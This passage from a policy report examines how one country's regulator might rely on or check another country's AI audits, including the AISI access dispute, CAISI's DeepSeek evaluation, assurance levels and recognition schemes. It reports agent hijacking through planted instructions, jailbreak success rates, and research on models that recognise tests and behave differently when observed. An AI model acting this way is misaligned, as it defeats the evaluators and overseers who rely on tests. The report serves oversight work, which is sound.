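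An institute often could not make that promise. In a country where a separate regulator enforces the law, the institute's opinion binds nobody unless the law gives it some effect. Without that legal effect, an agreement between two institutes would save Larch no work. It could still help prepare for mutual recognition, as joint inspections did for medicines regulators, because institutes that use the same tests can see how often their results agree.

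### Who decides whether a foreign test happens

AISI has no legal right to test models, so it depends on developers to provide them. Developers had routinely given it models before release, but in 2026 the US government interfered with that arrangement.

Anthropic did not give AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1, a successor to the model it had restricted in April. Mint reported that Anthropic said the new model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a September letter to a parliamentary committee, and added that AISI still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

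On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

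The report relied on unnamed officials, but a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard carried. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. AISI's early access to Astra only weeks earlier is hard to reconcile with that policy unless the American tests of Astra came first.

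On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its position. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced that AISI would keep its access to the most powerful models before release (Bloomberg, via NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The public evidence for the reversal comes mostly from the British side, and it is unclear from that evidence whether American testers still go first.

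EU officials had also complained that they lacked access to Mythos. The Commission has legal powers to investigate that AISI lacks, but the AI Act limits them to models on the EU market. If Anthropic offers a model only to American organisations, the Commission may have no legal basis for examining it, even though criminals could use a stolen copy against European hospitals.

The American request had a reasonable basis. A model as good at hacking as Mythos could help an attacker, and a government might want to repair its own systems before anyone abroad, even an ally, had the model. Washington reportedly asked the companies to wait, not to refuse. But if a company releases a model as soon as the American review ends, a foreign institute that has to wait loses its chance to test before release. That seems to have happened with the September models.

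The dispute shows that a home state can prevent a foreign check without publishing an order or passing a law. According to the reports, the White House made a request, and Anthropic appears to have followed it. The June directive on Mythos and Fable had already shown that Washington could impose a binding restriction if the companies resisted.

British ministers could only lobby, since no law made AISI's tests a condition of sale and they had nothing like the delisting threat that got American inspectors into Chinese audit firms. A law requiring a test before sale would give ministers bargaining power, but if Washington refused their terms and they blocked the sale, British users would lose the product.

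### When one state tests a rival's models

A home state loses most of this control once a developer publishes its model's weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its weights, so CAISI could test its models without permission from the company or from Beijing. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, including how closely their answers followed Chinese Communist Party positions. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek that September.

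CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI and Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic. It downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on its own servers. It used 19 benchmarks, some of them public and some that it had built privately with universities and other federal agencies. These were the main findings:

- The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
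- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.
- With a common jailbreaking technique, a way of phrasing a request to get round a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests. The American models answered 8%.
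- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.
- One American model cost 35% less than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, said the report showed "American AI dominates". Critics, including developers of open models, saw this as evidence that the evaluation was partly advertising. The findings on price and overall performance support that view, since they have little to do with safety. The finding on narratives may matter to users, but it depends on officials' judgement of which narratives are misleading.

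Some critics also thought the comparison unfair. People use closed American models through the company's own service, which can add filters, whereas CAISI ran DeepSeek's models without one. The gap between 94% and 8% may therefore reflect how the companies distribute their models as much as the models themselves. But a business that downloads DeepSeek's weights gets what CAISI tested, so the result is relevant to that business even if the comparison favors American companies.

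CAISI handles American models differently because their developers cooperate with it. Avcıoğlu (2026) reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so its testers can examine American models much more closely than a foreign regulator could. But CAISI has not published all of this work. A foreign regulator who read only its public reports could form a worse impression of Chinese models than of American ones, partly because CAISI is freer to criticise Chinese models in public.

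Country B can use CAISI's report without trusting CAISI's motives, because the model's weights are public. B's testers could repeat the hijacking tests on the same version of the model, at least where the benchmarks are also public, and check for a similar result, as any country could with Germany's tests of Italian-approved diesels. China's testers could do the same with open American models such as gpt-oss, but would have much less access to the closed models that lead the field.

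### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of government leaders, AI executives and researchers that ended in a joint declaration, reproduced in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration's second commitment is the most relevant to foreign oversight. The signatories promise to ensure strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation.

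The words "or recognized" let B's authority use an international standard, an industry code or A's standard instead of writing its own. But the signatories recognise standards, not each other's checks, so B could adopt A's standard and still insist on checking Larch itself. The phrase also does not settle whose authority counts when Larch is based in A and sells in B. The text supports both Larch's argument that it only has to satisfy A and B's reply that its own authority is competent for models sold in B.

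Where no authority has set or recognised a standard for frontier models, the commitment has nothing to apply to. This is a problem for the American signatories, because their federal government relies on voluntary commitments. It is a smaller problem for the French signatories, because the European Commission, though not strictly a national authority, supervises them under the AI Act.

Developers also agree to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". An American request to hold a model back might count as an existing arrangement, in which case a developer could follow it without breaking this commitment.

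The promise to publish may be the most useful part of the declaration. The signatories agree to release the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, so that others can compare them, and to create a shared public repository, which could hold testing protocols, benchmarks and stress-test results. If A and B both published their findings, B could see how often A's results matched its own without negotiating access each time. Limiting publication to non-sensitive findings would exclude much of what B most needs, such as exactly how testers got a model to help with a weapon. The declaration also gives the institutes' network a role in making methods and results more comparable.

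The signatories are more cautious about incidents. They recognise the value of classifying incidents the same way, sharing timely information, and exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments do commit to offering whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns. Developers commit to having mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.

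Signatories face no penalty for breaking these promises. The French presidency's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, and the signatories set no shared limits on risk. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

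Even the list of signatories is uncertain. The Dutch government names nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. Stanciuc counted six, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. Those three may have taken part without signing, or signed later. Both lists include the companies Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. The home states of most frontier developers are therefore outside it. A host country such as Canada has OpenAI's promise to support independent evaluation, but the US government has not promised to allow it.

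### An index that scores recognition

The same month, the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which assesses how well prepared 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and Chinese developers including Alibaba and Tencent contributed. One of the report's 22 indicators combines mutual recognition of certification with dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement.

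Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries (at most seven) reached the top two tiers, S and A, on this indicator, while 14 reached them for taking part in international bodies, standards work and the sharing of evaluation protocols. This fits the institutes' experience, as they have found it much easier to meet and swap methods than to rely on one another.

The recognition score mostly measures cross-border enforcement. It is based on six facts, such as whether the country has joined in cross-border investigations and whether its courts or regulators have ruled on foreign AI providers. Only one concerns mutual recognition, which is whether the national accreditation body has signed the international arrangements for laboratories and certifiers. Those arrangements cover every kind of testing, including many unrelated to AI. A country needs that signature to reach tier S but not tier A, and a country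 that has signed but meets none of the other conditions is placed in the bottom tier, D. The figure of under 30% therefore cannot show how many countries would accept a foreign safety test.

The World Internet Conference recommends that governments begin by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". It notes that testers can reach different conclusions about the same model if they use different benchmarks or attack it in different ways. The institutes' network took a step towards a common approach in February 2026, when it published points of agreement on automated testing. But its last published joint exercise was from July 2025, and the United States, home to most of the developers whose models other countries want tested, had not taken part.

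## What would a foreign regulator need in order to check an AI audit?

If government testers who meet regularly still do not accept each other's results, a regulator will need good reasons to accept a foreign audit. The auditors examined one version of a product that the developer may soon change, used methods that other experts may reject, and saw only what the developer showed them. Country B's regulator therefore needs to know how country A's auditors reached their conclusion about Larch, the hypothetical developer, and needs a way to check at least part of their work.

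### Why an audit is harder to accept than a certificate

An AI product, unlike a kettle, can change after it passes a safety test. The developer can retrain the model, or leave the model alone and edit its standing instructions, loosen a filter, connect a new tool, or send some customers' questions to a different model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls this configuration drift and warns that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. It also reports that some companies switch to a weaker version of a model when their servers are busy, without telling the people testing it, so two tests on the same afternoon may examine different products.

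Their remedy is a certificate that lists the conditions it rests on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and lapses when one of them changes. There is no agreement on how large a change should require a new audit. If B accepted such a certificate, it would need either prompt reports of changes from Larch or automatic checks that could detect them from outside. Researchers have begun to build software that monitors a model's answers for signs that the developer has altered it.

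Auditors of frontier models also have no common criteria for what counts as a dangerous capability or a passing result, and the safety institutes' joint tests showed that a score can depend heavily on small choices of method. So A and B could both do honest, competent work and still disagree about whether Larch's model is safe enough to release.

Results also depend on access. Most outside evaluators get no more access than an ordinary customer, and few get longer than a few weeks. An auditor who can only send questions to the finished product learns how it behaves with its safeguards on. If Larch lets the auditor switch the safeguards off, the auditor can also learn what the model would do if they failed. The auditor might report "no evidence of danger" in either case, but B should give the second report much more weight.

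A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, much as Volkswagen's software did. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed what developers and outside researchers had published about this. Some frontier models recognised that they were being tested and did not always mention it in their written reasoning. In one set of experiments, models misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed their reasoning about being tested. None of the reports reviewed had measured the same behaviour under both test conditions and matched everyday ones. Nobody can yet say how far test results for these models overstate their safety, but a regulator already has reason to be careful about reassuring results.

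A model that helped a tester break into a network has that ability whether or not it recognised the test, but a model that refused might behave differently with real customers. Suppose A allows a model to deceive its user in at most 10% of tasks, and Larch's model does so in 5% of A's tests. If the model deceives real customers 25% of the time, A was wrong to pass it. Running the same tests a thousand more times would not reveal the mistake, because the result would still be about 5%.

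B can look for this gap without Larch's cooperation. Its staff could give the model the same task twice, once worded as a typical test and once as an ordinary customer's request, and compare the results. They should report the results separately, because an average would hide the difference. Vishwarupe and colleagues put this comparison ahead of evidence from inside the model, which outsiders can seldom obtain. When a test scenario has no everyday equivalent, they recommend that the auditor record the difference as unknown and make a weaker claim.

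### How much the auditor saw

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI assurance levels (AALs) for stating how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, the auditor takes many of the company's statements on trust, while at the higher levels it checks more of them directly and allows for the possibility that the company is lying.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor might conclude | What the audit could miss |
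|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off, and a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and anything the company conceals |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the models' internal workings, samples of training and test logs, safety documents, and staff in several departments | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, secret training runs, and skilled fraud |
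| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | The company has trained no undisclosed model above an agreed size | Collusion between several parties, or tampering with the monitoring equipment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company has kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

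The authors recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer for now, and want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 already achievable. They cited an early example, in which METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in common methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible and thought both might be possible in 2027, but described those dates as uncertain.

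Several of the authors work for organisations that test models or could sell audits, so they stand to gain from more auditing, but they acknowledge how little an AAL-1 audit establishes. If A's regulator approved Larch based on one, B would be relying heavily on Larch's own statements, as foreign aviation authorities relied on Boeing's. An AAL-2 audit would give B direct evidence about the parts of Larch that the auditors sampled. Neither audit would be likely to expose a determined deception. The White House accord does not prescribe a single method of testing, so audits under it could be at any level, and a foreign regulator should ask which level was used.

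The paper's rough estimate is $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 or AAL-4. In the earlier example, repeating A's audit cost B $20 million, and B broke even if A missed 5% of serious defects. At $1 million, with the other assumptions unchanged, B would break even at 0.25%. But a second audit can also delay a useful product and give thieves another place to look for Larch's secrets, and these harms may outweigh the fee.

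The levels depend on auditors having access. Brundage and colleagues name China as the most notable country that produces many frontier systems but lags in outside assessment. They knew of no third-party test of a Chinese model before its release. Chinese law requires companies to store some data locally and restricts its transfer abroad, which could prevent foreign auditors from working remotely. American investment reviews and export controls create similar barriers in the other direction. Auditors may also struggle with the language and with judging a company's safety culture, and rival governments may not want them there.

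Competing governments are unlikely to give each other deep access, so one proposal is to have independent private auditors act as intermediaries. But American inspectors were long shut out of Chinese audit firms, including members of international networks, which suggests that private firms would not solve the problem on their own.

The framework also focuses on models with private weights, and its authors say only part of it applies to open ones. B can run its own tests on an open Chinese model, but the weights do not show how the developer makes safety decisions or what other models it keeps for its own use.

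### Reviews of a developer's safety framework

Auditors can also check a developer against its own published safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk. By May 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks, and Anthropic and G42, of the United Arab Emirates, had committed to outside compliance reviews. The yearly audit that Illinois will require is largely a compliance review.

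A compliance reviewer could establish that Larch ran the tests its framework promises, that the right executives saw the results before release, and that the promised safeguards were in place. The strength of these findings depends on the evidence. Organisation charts and published policies may show that Larch has a safety committee. Minutes and internal reports show what the committee was told, and staff interviews can reveal whether anyone listens to the committee. The reviewer has to examine the system itself to confirm that a safeguard works.

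The reviewer also needs promises specific enough to check. OpenAI's first framework described its risk thresholds as "speculative" and subject to further refinement. If Larch promises only "appropriate" testing, almost anything it does will comply. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies replace optional wording with commitments that specify what will trigger an action, and that reviewers list the promises too vague to assess, which could help B judge Larch's framework.

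Interviews also have limits, because employees may fear retaliation, worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement, or not want to delay a release that would raise the value of their shares. Private interviews and protection for whistleblowers can help. The reviewer may also want to keep Larch as a client. Accounting firms have long experience of compliance reviews but know little about frontier AI, while specialist testers such as METR know frontier AI but have little experience of compliance reviews, so the authors suggest combining them. They argue mainly from auditing in other industries, which is good evidence about incentives but cannot show how often reviewers of AI companies would miss something.

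A and B could divide this work. Judging whether a published framework is strict enough under B's law takes expertise but little access, so B's staff could do most of it at home. Checking whether Larch follows the framework requires access to its records and employees, which A can reach more easily. B would decide for itself what level of safety is sufficient, but it would still need some of A's findings about Larch's conduct, because a strict framework is not adequate if the company applies it badly.

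### Tools for checking a foreign auditor

B has several ways to find out whether A's auditors did good work. The more thorough ones generally expose more of Larch's secrets.

| Tool | What B could discover | Secret material B would see |
|---|---|---|
| Common report format | Missing tests, an outdated model version, access that Larch refused | Little, if A sends a redacted report |
| Published methods | Weak or badly designed tests | None, unless A shares the test questions |
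| Observed audits | Auditors who lack skill or defer to Larch | Whatever the auditors examine that day |
| Joint teams | Mistakes, while there is still time to correct them | Most of what A's auditors see |
| Peer review of A's regulator | Too few staff, political pressure, poor follow-up | Case files and some audit evidence |
| Repeat tests on a sample | False or careless results | The sampled tests, and the model |

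**Report formats.** Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, every report would give its scope, assurance level, conclusions and reasoning, and explain any exclusions. Vishwarupe and colleagues would add details that let a reader judge each test, such as the exact model version, the date, the tools and settings, the number of attempts, any cases the auditor left out, and the uncertainty in the result. B would then see if A's auditors had tested last month's model, although a dishonest auditor could still falsify these details.

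B also has to decide how to handle redactions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report, it read an unredacted version and could say publicly whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. B could accept a similar statement from A's auditors, or send one cleared official to read the full text on A's premises.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors would publish their evidence where this was safe and otherwise let approved reviewers examine it in confidence. If even confidential review was too dangerous, they could mention the result but not use it to argue that a model was below a danger threshold.

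B could adopt the same rule for foreign audits and refuse to base approval on a finding if A would not show the evidence to anyone from B. The rule would be hardest to apply to biological and chemical weapons, where A has the best reasons for secrecy and a second set of tests would create the most dangerous material. B might make an exception there, but it should recognise that it would be taking A's word for the finding.

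**Published methods.** When A publishes how its auditors test models, outside experts can criticise the method before B relies on any result. Publication is often incomplete. After Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK's AI Security Institute published its own evaluation. But Anthropic redacted key parts of the risk assessment, and according to the NeurIPS proposal, outsiders could not reproduce the findings behind the safety claims.

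If A published the test questions too, Larch could train its model on them, and some of the biology questions would help an attacker. A could instead publish its procedure, keep the questions secret, and hide distinctive text among them so that testers could later detect whether a developer had trained on them. If auditors also recorded their questions and pass criteria before seeing any results, B would know that nobody had changed the criteria afterwards.

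**Observed audits and joint teams.** B's officials could watch A's auditors at work, as medicines regulators do with foreign inspectorates and Common Criteria members do with foreign certification bodies. They might notice that the auditors accept every answer from Larch's engineers, or run out of time before they reach the security systems. The auditors will probably be more careful than usual while someone is watching, so a good visit shows that they can do the work well, but not necessarily that they normally do.

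In a joint team, B's staff would do part of the audit. They could ask Larch for a missing document or propose another test while the model was still available. They could bring skills that A's staff lack, such as fluency in B's language. But if they then decided whether to accept the result, they would be judging work that was partly their own, after months of working alongside A's staff, so B might want different officials to make that decision.

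Observers and joint teams both let foreign officials see sensitive material. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Larch could limit the risk by escorting visitors, logging which files they open, and showing each team member only the part of the company they are auditing. Another method is to run tests inside protected hardware, so that the auditors never see the model's weights and the developer never sees the questions. Anthropic and the British institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. A government that bars foreigners from a model, as Washington did in June 2026, would rule out both arrangements.

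In a peer review, officials from other countries could examine country A's regulator instead of a single audit. They would look at whether it has enough qualified staff, who can dismiss its head, how it chooses which audits to inspect, and what it did the last time an auditor performed badly. They could find a weakness that affects every developer the regulator supervises, but they would probably not notice a mistake in the audit of Larch's latest model.

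Brundage and colleagues propose a permanent body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, the American board that inspects company auditors. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members, so that no single government controls it. The body could also repeat audits with a second auditor who had the same access, and measure how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. That rate of agreement would be especially useful to B, because it would show how much a conclusion depends on the auditor.

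### Repeating a sample of the tests

B can check A's results directly by re-running some of the tests. Suppose A's audit of Larch reports 50 test results, of which 5 are false. The auditors may have made them up, recorded them wrongly or used the wrong version of the model. Without knowing this, B picks 10 of the 50 tests at random and re-runs them.

B misses the problem only if all 5 false results are among the 40 it did not pick. The chance that a particular false result is among those 40 is 40 in 50. If it is, 39 of the remaining 49 results are also ones B left out, so the chance for another false result is 39 in 49, and so on:

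(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ÷ (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 0.31

B therefore misses all the false results about 31% of the time and finds at least one about 69% of the time. If it re-runs 20 tests, it leaves out 30:

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26) ÷ (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 0.07

The chance of finding at least one false result rises to about 93%. To reach 95%, B would have to re-run 22 tests. Sampling is much less effective when false results are rare. If only 1 of the 50 were false, B would have a 20% chance of finding it with 10 tests and a 40% chance with 20.

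These figures hold only if a re-run always exposes a false result and never contradicts a true one, but the results of AI model tests vary from run to run. If a re-run had a 5% chance of contradicting a true result, B would find at least one mismatch in 10 tests about 40% of the time, even if A's auditors had made no mistakes. A and B should agree beforehand on how large a difference counts as a mismatch. After a single mismatch, B should ask for the auditors' logs before accusing anyone.

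B also has to choose which tests to re-run at random, and should do so only after A has submitted its report. If A withholds 15 of its 50 tests as too sensitive, and the 5 false results are among them, B will not find them even if it re-runs all the other 35. Larch must also keep the audited version available, or B will be testing a different model.

Random checks can also improve the auditors' work. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, economists tested changes to factory pollution audits. Under the existing system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat a sample of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report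 falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the repeat measurements alone. The results suggest that B should care who chooses and pays Larch's auditor.

The model may be dangerous even if all 50 results are accurate. Re-running A's tests repeats any weakness in them, so B also needs to run some tests of its own.

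Repeating A's tests also cannot reveal dangers that A never tested for. If A's auditors did not examine whether the model could help attack a power grid, B could re-run all 50 tests and learn nothing about that danger. A common report format would help because B could compare A's list of tests with its own, but it would not help with a danger that neither country had thought of.

B also cannot re-run a test on a model that Larch never showed to anyone. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers keep many models at once, including research versions, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A's audit could be right about the product on sale and miss a riskier system that Larch's engineers use every day.

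They call this the completeness problem and do not claim to have solved it. One partial answer is to compare Larch's total use of computing power with its declared training runs, since a large hidden model would leave some of the computing unexplained. B could not do this from abroad without Larch's records, and the method would miss important acts that use almost no computing, such as an engineer switching off a safety feature or carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

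Auditors have to learn about such acts from interviews, security logs or whistleblowers, and Larch may refuse to provide the interviews or logs. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors treat an unjustified refusal as evidence against the company, as financial auditors do. B could go further by requiring A's report to list every refusal. It could also decline to rely on the audit for any subject where Larch refused without good reason.

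## Which recognition schemes have been proposed for AI, and would they raise or lower standards?

B can check a foreign audit in these ways without joining a permanent scheme. Researchers have also proposed permanent schemes in which many countries would accept one another's AI oversight, but none was operating by early December 2026. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed agreements, reports that many existing international initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

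The effect on standards would depend mainly on who judges the home regulator and whether developers can choose which regulator oversees them. If Larch can pick the most lenient regulator that B recognises, B's protection falls to that regulator's level. But if a state has to improve its oversight to reach a large market, recognition can raise standards there. Both outcomes have occurred in other industries.

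### An international body that certifies states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. The organisation would examine whether each state had put agreed international standards into its law and could reliably enforce them. Companies would still deal with their domestic regulators.

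The authors sketch one possible set of standards, under which a certified state would license three things:

- the development and release of models trained with more than a set amount of computing, such as 10²⁴ operations
- the companies that train such models
- data centres above a certain size, such as 1,000 specialised chips, which would have to refuse computing power to unlicensed AI developers and report large training runs.

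Trager and colleagues' proposal borrows from the UN agencies for aviation and shipping, which audit how well states supervise their airlines and ships. It also draws on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that checks whether countries' measures against money laundering work in practice. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) instead proposes a body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to harmonise and monitor domestic AI rules. Trager and colleagues prefer to leave contact with companies to domestic regulators, partly because states with leading developers would then worry less about losing secrets.

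If a state failed certification, certified states could ban imports of goods whose supply chains included its AI, and refuse to sell it AI chips. In a stronger version, states would have to write these restrictions into their own law to be certified. Governments often hope that others will punish a cheat, but under this design the punishment would follow unless they agreed to stop it. Trager and colleagues accept that the stronger version would be harder to launch and might unravel if a state with a large market left.

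A state would join to keep its access to markets and chips. There is some evidence that this incentive works: Steven Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. But customs officers would struggle to apply an import ban to AI. A foreign company might have used an uncertified model to design a car or write part of a program, and nothing in the finished product would reveal it.

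The organisation would have limited access to developers. It could monitor a company directly if the home state asked, which would suit country C, whose regulator has a dozen employees. C would keep the power to punish while the organisation did the technical work. A government that wanted to protect a national champion would have little reason to ask, so this service would help weak regulators more than it exposed lenient ones. The paper also suggests a registry of AI chips, which would give the organisation some information that did not come from the home regulator.

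They consider making direct monitoring a condition of trade for some states, but expect that to be controversial. Designing the organisation's board is also difficult. They suggest giving states with advanced AI industries a greater say on it, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for advanced nuclear states. Those states might not join otherwise, but this would let the home states of the leading developers help run the body that judged them.

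### Private checkers that several states accept

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, would give much of the daily work to private companies. Their scheme, which they first published in 2019, has four steps:

1. A government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low rate of accidents.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence and show that their methods achieve the outcome.
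3. The government requires developers and other companies to buy services from a licensed private regulator, which can set detailed rules, monitor its clients and penalise violations.
4. The government audits the private regulators against the outcome.

Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures cannot turn broad aims into technical rules quickly enough, while industry standards bodies make value judgements without answering to voters. Under their scheme, elected governments would still choose the aims, and private regulators would compete to find better ways of meeting them.

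One private regulator could hold licences from several countries and adapt its service to each one's requirements, in which case country B would do its own audit of the regulator. B could also recognise tests that a private regulator had carried out in country A against a common standard. B would then probably rely on A to audit the regulator, so a weak government audit in A could affect people in B.

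Government audits would work best for harms that happen often enough to count. A bank's private regulator soon builds up a record on fraud, but catastrophes are rare. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year under a lax private regulator and 0.1% under a careful one. The lax regulator would still have about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of a clean record after ten years, compared with 99% for the careful one. B could not tell them apart by waiting, so it would have to repeat some of their tests.

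Clark works for Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market, although the argument does not depend on his position. The authors also say that regulatory markets will not work in all circumstances. In mid-2026 the market still lacked suppliers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that no ecosystem of certified assessors existed yet and projects that the necessary groundwork will take several years.

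Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) also rely on private checkers in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*. They want countries' rules to overlap by design, partly to stop companies from shopping for a favourable regulator. Their plan for standards bodies makes certification and assurance the "unifying layer", and their plan for governments schedules cross-border integration three to five years after the start. Google's charitable arm paid for the report.

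If this layer used the existing accreditation networks, an accreditation body would judge each certifier, could inspect the certifier's files, and could withdraw its accreditation. Nobody would judge the home regulator, because the certificate would not depend on a regulator. A government might join so that its companies needed only one certificate for several markets. The certificate would be no more useful to B than the standard behind it, and ISO/IEC 42001 has no test for dangerous capabilities.

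### Governments that rely on one another

The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, proposed "AI adequacy". In the version set out in its *Generative AI* (2023), a developer could release its model after a rigorous self-assessment under a code of practice, and only high-risk uses would need outside assessment. Despite the name, this has little in common with an EU adequacy decision. The report compares its proposed tools to the EU's standard data contracts, which companies use when there is no adequacy decision. Under this version, B would be trusting Larch and would have no occasion to judge A's regulator.

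CERRE's *Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) introduces a later paper by Gianclaudio Malgieri, a law professor at Leiden University, who draws principles from the GDPR and the EU's AI Act that he thinks could form the basis of a global approach. Shared principles would make it easier to compare two countries' laws, but somebody would still have to check whether each regulator applied them. If the EU handled this as it does for data, the European Commission would do the checking. *EU adequacy assessments* (2025), an article in the Common Market Law Review, concludes that the Commission's process and criteria for data have become more robust but that it still applies them inconsistently.

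Two papers from Oxford propose more modest arrangements. While the British government was preparing a bill on frontier AI, *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) reported the conclusions of an expert meeting. It recommends that Britain rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible, but keep the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency. The law would cover foreign companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the UK.

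British authorities would therefore judge the home regulator on whatever it was willing to show them, and could stop relying on that regulator without breaking a treaty. Much would depend on how they decided which assurances were credible. The experts also suggest offering free evaluations and safety certification to developers of open-weight models. This is a sensible way to attract them, since they have little to fear from exclusion when anyone can download their models. But the plan needs a law, and the UK government's AI update of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill.

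*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) considers what the British AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office could share. Its many options include agreeing who tests which systems, measuring risk in the same way, and mutually recognising evaluation results. The authors think the institute's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks could help the AI Office, and help developers show that they comply with the AI Act.

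The paper also recommends that the two sides work separately when a test involves sensitive information, such as a national security evaluation before release. These tests are often the most expensive to repeat and the ones a host most needs, so recognition might apply mainly to less sensitive tests, especially after release. In March 2025 recognition would also have worked in only one direction, because the institute had tested 16 models and the AI Office none. Each side could still set its own limit on acceptable risk, so B could accept A's score on a hacking test but refuse a model that A had approved.

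| Scheme | Who judges the home regulator | What the judge can see | What happens after a failure | Why a state might join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | An international organisation | Laws and enforcement, and companies if the home state asks | Import bans and chip export controls | Access to markets and chips |
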